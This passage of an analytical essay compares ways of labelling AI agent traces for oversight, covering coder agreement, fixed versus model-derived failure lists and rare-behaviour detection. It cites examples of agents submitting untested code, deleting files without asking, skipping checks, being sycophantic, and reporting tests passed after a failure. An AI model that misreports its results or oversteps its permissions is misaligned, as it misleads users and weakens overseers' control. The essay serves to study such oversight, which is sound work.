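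The detailed labels can still be useful. In one trace, they showed SWE-agent writing that it would be prudent to test its changes, recognizing that it couldn't, and submitting them anyway. In a later sample of 32 traces, this pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed repairs and 1 of 16 successful ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in three, so it is too early to treat the pattern as a warning sign.

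### What agreement between coders shows

Researchers usually defend a list by showing that two people apply it in the same way. The standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each kept using the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

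When two of the researchers coded 20 new sentences from papers with Act·ONOMY, kappa was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. Agreement was lower on passages from real traces. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Level | Same label | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 85.9% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Sub-action | 48.4% | 0.44 | 9% |
| Detailed category | 29.7% | 0.27 | 4% |

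(Gao and colleagues give the sample as 90 passages, but the percentages fit 64 exactly, with 55, 31 and 19 matches, and no whole numbers out of 90.)

People agreed well on broad categories, such as whether an agent was evaluating something, but chose the same detailed category less than a third of the time. The "submit anyway" pattern depends on these detailed categories, so another reader might not have found it.

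Language models agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people. At the most detailed level, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 between pairs of models, but only from 0.27 to 0.33 between people and models. The samples differed, and the comparison between models covered only passages that all three models had picked out. Even so, the gap suggests that models interpret passages in similar ways that people don't share, and that a second model is a weak check on the first.

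High agreement also doesn't show that a list is complete. If a list had only two labels, "runs a command" and "writes a message", coders would agree almost perfectly, but their counts couldn't distinguish an agent that reads files from one that deletes them. Merging labels that coders confuse may raise kappa by removing a distinction that an overseer needs.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*. Their program accepts a new list of failures only after four language models apply it consistently, but they state that this consistency doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

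*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merges more than sixty failure categories from 27 papers into six groups, and argues that agreement between research teams is better evidence than one team's internal consistency. That seems right, but teams that study similar tasks can all miss the same behavior.

Letting coders answer "none of these" and publishing how often they do would test completeness more directly. Someone should also read a random sample of the unlabeled passages, because a program that skips a passage never checks whether any label fits it.

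### A list built from traces

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, built their list from what agents did. They collected 408 traces by running eight models three times on each of 17 everyday tasks, such as explaining how to limit a child's tablet use. A language model played the user. Three of the researchers and three language models then compared the traces and proposed 716 ways the agents differed. Merging and pruning reduced these to 23 dimensions in five groups: interaction with users, information gathering, decisions, task management and output.

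Each dimension has a fixed set of answers. For example, an agent may ask the user questions before its first answer, after it, both before and after, or never. The "never" option is useful because it lets reviewers record an omission, which leaves no passage to label.

Song and colleagues then had 18 models attempt 86 new tasks three times each, and a language model scored all 4,644 traces on the 23 dimensions. The main findings were:

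- Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions and offered alternatives when a user's requirements conflicted. Qwen and Google models more often left assumptions unstated or changed the requirements without making this clear.
- Profiles were fairly stable across tasks. A profile built from half the tasks matched the same model's profile on the other half about 90% of the time.
- When asked how they typically behave, models picked their actual most common behavior on 51% of dimensions. Random answers would have been right 33% of the time.
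- Instructions to adopt a model's rarest behavior on each dimension raised its average frequency from under 4% to about 22%. Instructions to use decorative symbols worked almost perfectly, but those about handling missing information had little or no effect.
- Training a small Gemma model on traces from Claude Opus 5 left its profile almost unchanged.

The result on self-reports matters most for oversight, because asking an agent about its habits is much cheaper than reading its traces.

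The model that scored the traces matched the majority of three human coders 83.5% of the time, with a reported kappa of 0.828. These figures imply chance agreement of 4%, which is surprisingly low for questions with about three possible answers each. Song and colleagues probably pooled the answers to all 23 questions before calculating chance agreement. If chance agreement is about one third, kappa is closer to 0.75, which is still good.

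They also coded 408 further traces in three ways: with their own list, with Act·ONOMY's sub-actions, and with ten basic human values from psychology, such as security and achievement. They measured how well the labels identified which of two models had produced a trace, and how well different judge models agreed on the labels. (The agreement measure, AC1, corrects for chance in a different way from kappa.)

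| List | Identifies the model | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' dimensions | 92.2% | 0.718 |
| Act·ONOMY sub-actions | 87.2% | 0.755 |
| Human values | 72.8% | 0.383 |

Guessing would identify the model half the time. The new list had an advantage in this test because its makers had set out to find differences between models. A behavior that every model shares would not help tell them apart, even if it were dangerous.

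The makers also removed dimensions whose differences didn't recur across tasks. That makes sense for a general profile, but it excludes the kind of one-off event that matters most in a safety review. The file agent that once deleted files without asking would look like any other agent on such a list. The study's agents could only search the web, run Python code, ask questions and give answers, so many harmful actions were unlikely.

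### Letting a model propose the categories

Open-ended methods start without a list of behaviors. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use one language model to attach short labels and quotations to each trace, and another to group the labels from a batch of traces into categories. A third compares the new categories with those found so far. The process stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new.

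They tested the program on traces that experts had already used to build a list of failures. The traces came from household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), research questions (GAIA) and online shopping (WebShop).

| Tasks | Experts' categories that the program also found | Program's categories that the experts also had | Individual failures whose expert explanation the program covered |
|---|---|---|---|
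| ALFWorld | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

Each side missed some of what the other found. Lu and colleagues describe three behaviors that were absent from the experts' lists:

- In ALFWorld, an agent sometimes took no action when it had to act. The experts had labels for invalid and impossible actions, but both assume that the agent tried something.
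- In GAIA, agents announced a change of plan and never carried it out. The experts' labels each belonged to one part of the agent, such as planning, so none could describe a gap between planning and acting.
- In WebShop, agents switched rapidly between paging through results and starting again without learning from either. The experts' list put this under "inefficient plan", together with problems that need different solutions.

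The program also missed many of the experts' explanations, especially in GAIA. Another language model decided which categories matched, so some categories that seemed new may be known failures described differently.

Cemri and colleagues compared two lists on 117 traces in which four experts had marked the failures. The same panel of language models coded the traces once with the experts' own hand-made list and once with a list that a program had derived from the traces. For broad areas of failure, the panel agreed more closely with the experts when it used the derived list (kappa 0.68) than when it used the hand-made one (0.52), even though the experts had used the hand-made list themselves.

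Open-ended methods still need enough traces to find rare behavior. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured this with 3,211 failed traces containing 26 detailed kinds of failure. Samples of 50 traces revealed every broad category but, on average, only 81% of the detailed kinds. With 2,000 traces, the average rose to 99%. The last kinds to appear included sycophancy and misreading a tool's output.

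These percentages can't include kinds of failure that never occurred in the 3,211 traces. If a behavior occurs in one trace in 1,000, a sample of 500 will miss it 61% of the time. A program that stops when new categories become scarce could easily finish before it reaches a trace that contains the behavior. Lu and colleagues' program also merges a new category into an existing one whenever the two seem compatible, so a rare behavior might not get its own category even if the program found it.

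Some patterns are visible only when traces are compared. A reviewer who reads traces one by one might never notice, for example, that an agent skips its checks mainly for one type of customer. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes patterns across groups of traces and links each one to supporting evidence.

Lists of failures can also miss improper behavior. Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a recurring way in which a run departs from its intended outcome, so an agent that completes its task by improper means may not count as failing. Similarly, a delivery robot that doesn't yield to pedestrians may still deliver on time.

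Open-ended methods also depend on the models that run them. Lu and colleagues found similar categories when they used different language models, but they note that this doesn't rule out blind spots that leading models share.

### Why keep a fixed list?

Fixed lists make comparisons possible. Song and colleagues could compare 18 models because they asked the same 23 questions about each. When Cemri and colleagues derived separate lists for six kinds of task, pairs of lists shared on average only 14% of their combined labels. If two agents are reviewed with different lists, a difference between their counts may come from the lists rather than the agents' behavior.

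The same problem arises when a list is revised. The final revision of Act·ONOMY made "generating" part of "reasoning", so an agent coded before and after that revision could seem to reason more without having changed. Reviewers who revise a list should therefore recode some old traces with the new version.

A list fixed in advance also keeps reviewers from inventing categories to fit the results. Suppose a reviewer compares two agents that behave identically, testing 20 independent categories at the 5% significance level. The probability of finding at least one spurious difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reviewers can still use categories suggested by the traces if they test those categories on new traces.

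General lists can also work nearly as well as tailored ones. Cemri and colleagues had SWE-agent check its own work on 50 software problems. It solved 25 without a check, 34 when it checked for the 14 failures on an older general list called MAST, and 35 when it used a list derived from its own traces. A difference of one problem is too small to favor either list.

However, any list can influence the person or program using it. In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues asked language models to predict whether a run had succeeded. When the models had to go through a list of failures item by item, they predicted failure too often, which lowered their accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. A reviewer using a checklist for deception might similarly report deception where there is none.

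Oversight works best when a fixed list tracks known behaviors and an open-ended search of fresh traces looks for candidates to add. Lu and colleagues found some support for combining the two approaches when they tried to predict failure from partial traces. Their categories and those from a simpler method often predicted failure better together than either set did alone.

### Do words like "deceive" and "intend" add information?

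Behavior lists already contain mental words. Act·ONOMY describes agents as reasoning, deciding and reflecting. Gao and colleagues argue that these labels capture something a list of commands leaves out. For example, SWE-agent's original categories record that the agent edited a file, but not how it evaluated the result and revised its approach.

Song and colleagues are more skeptical about describing agents by their values and personality traits. They point out that no one can tell from a high openness score whether an agent will explore several options, look for more information or commit early to one approach. The low agreement on human values in their comparison supports this view. But Act·ONOMY had the highest agreement even though it uses mental words, so the problem may be how far a word is from anything visible in a trace. Judges also had an easier task with Act·ONOMY, because they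 only had to agree on whether each sub-action was present.

A reviewer can read too much into an agent's behavior even with a familiar label like "planning". If the reviewer applies it whenever an agent writes that it will change its approach, the GAIA agents that never made the changes they announced would get credit for planning. Labeling the announcement and the action separately would be safer.

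Neither study tested "deceive" or "intend", which assume more. Suppose a coding agent runs a test that fails, then tells the user that all tests passed. The trace shows that the statement was false and that the agent had received the correct result. It doesn't show that the agent used that result when writing the report, or that it wrote the report to mislead the user. The label "reports success after a failed test" describes the event without assuming either.

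But a reviewer who avoids the word "deceive" could miss a useful prediction. Telling an agent that the user can see the test results should make its false reports rarer if it is trying to mislead, and should matter less if it is merely careless. An overseer could check this by running the same tasks with and without telling the agent what the user can see, keeping the test results equally visible to the agent each time. Otherwise, the agent might correct its report only because something had drawn its attention to the failed test.
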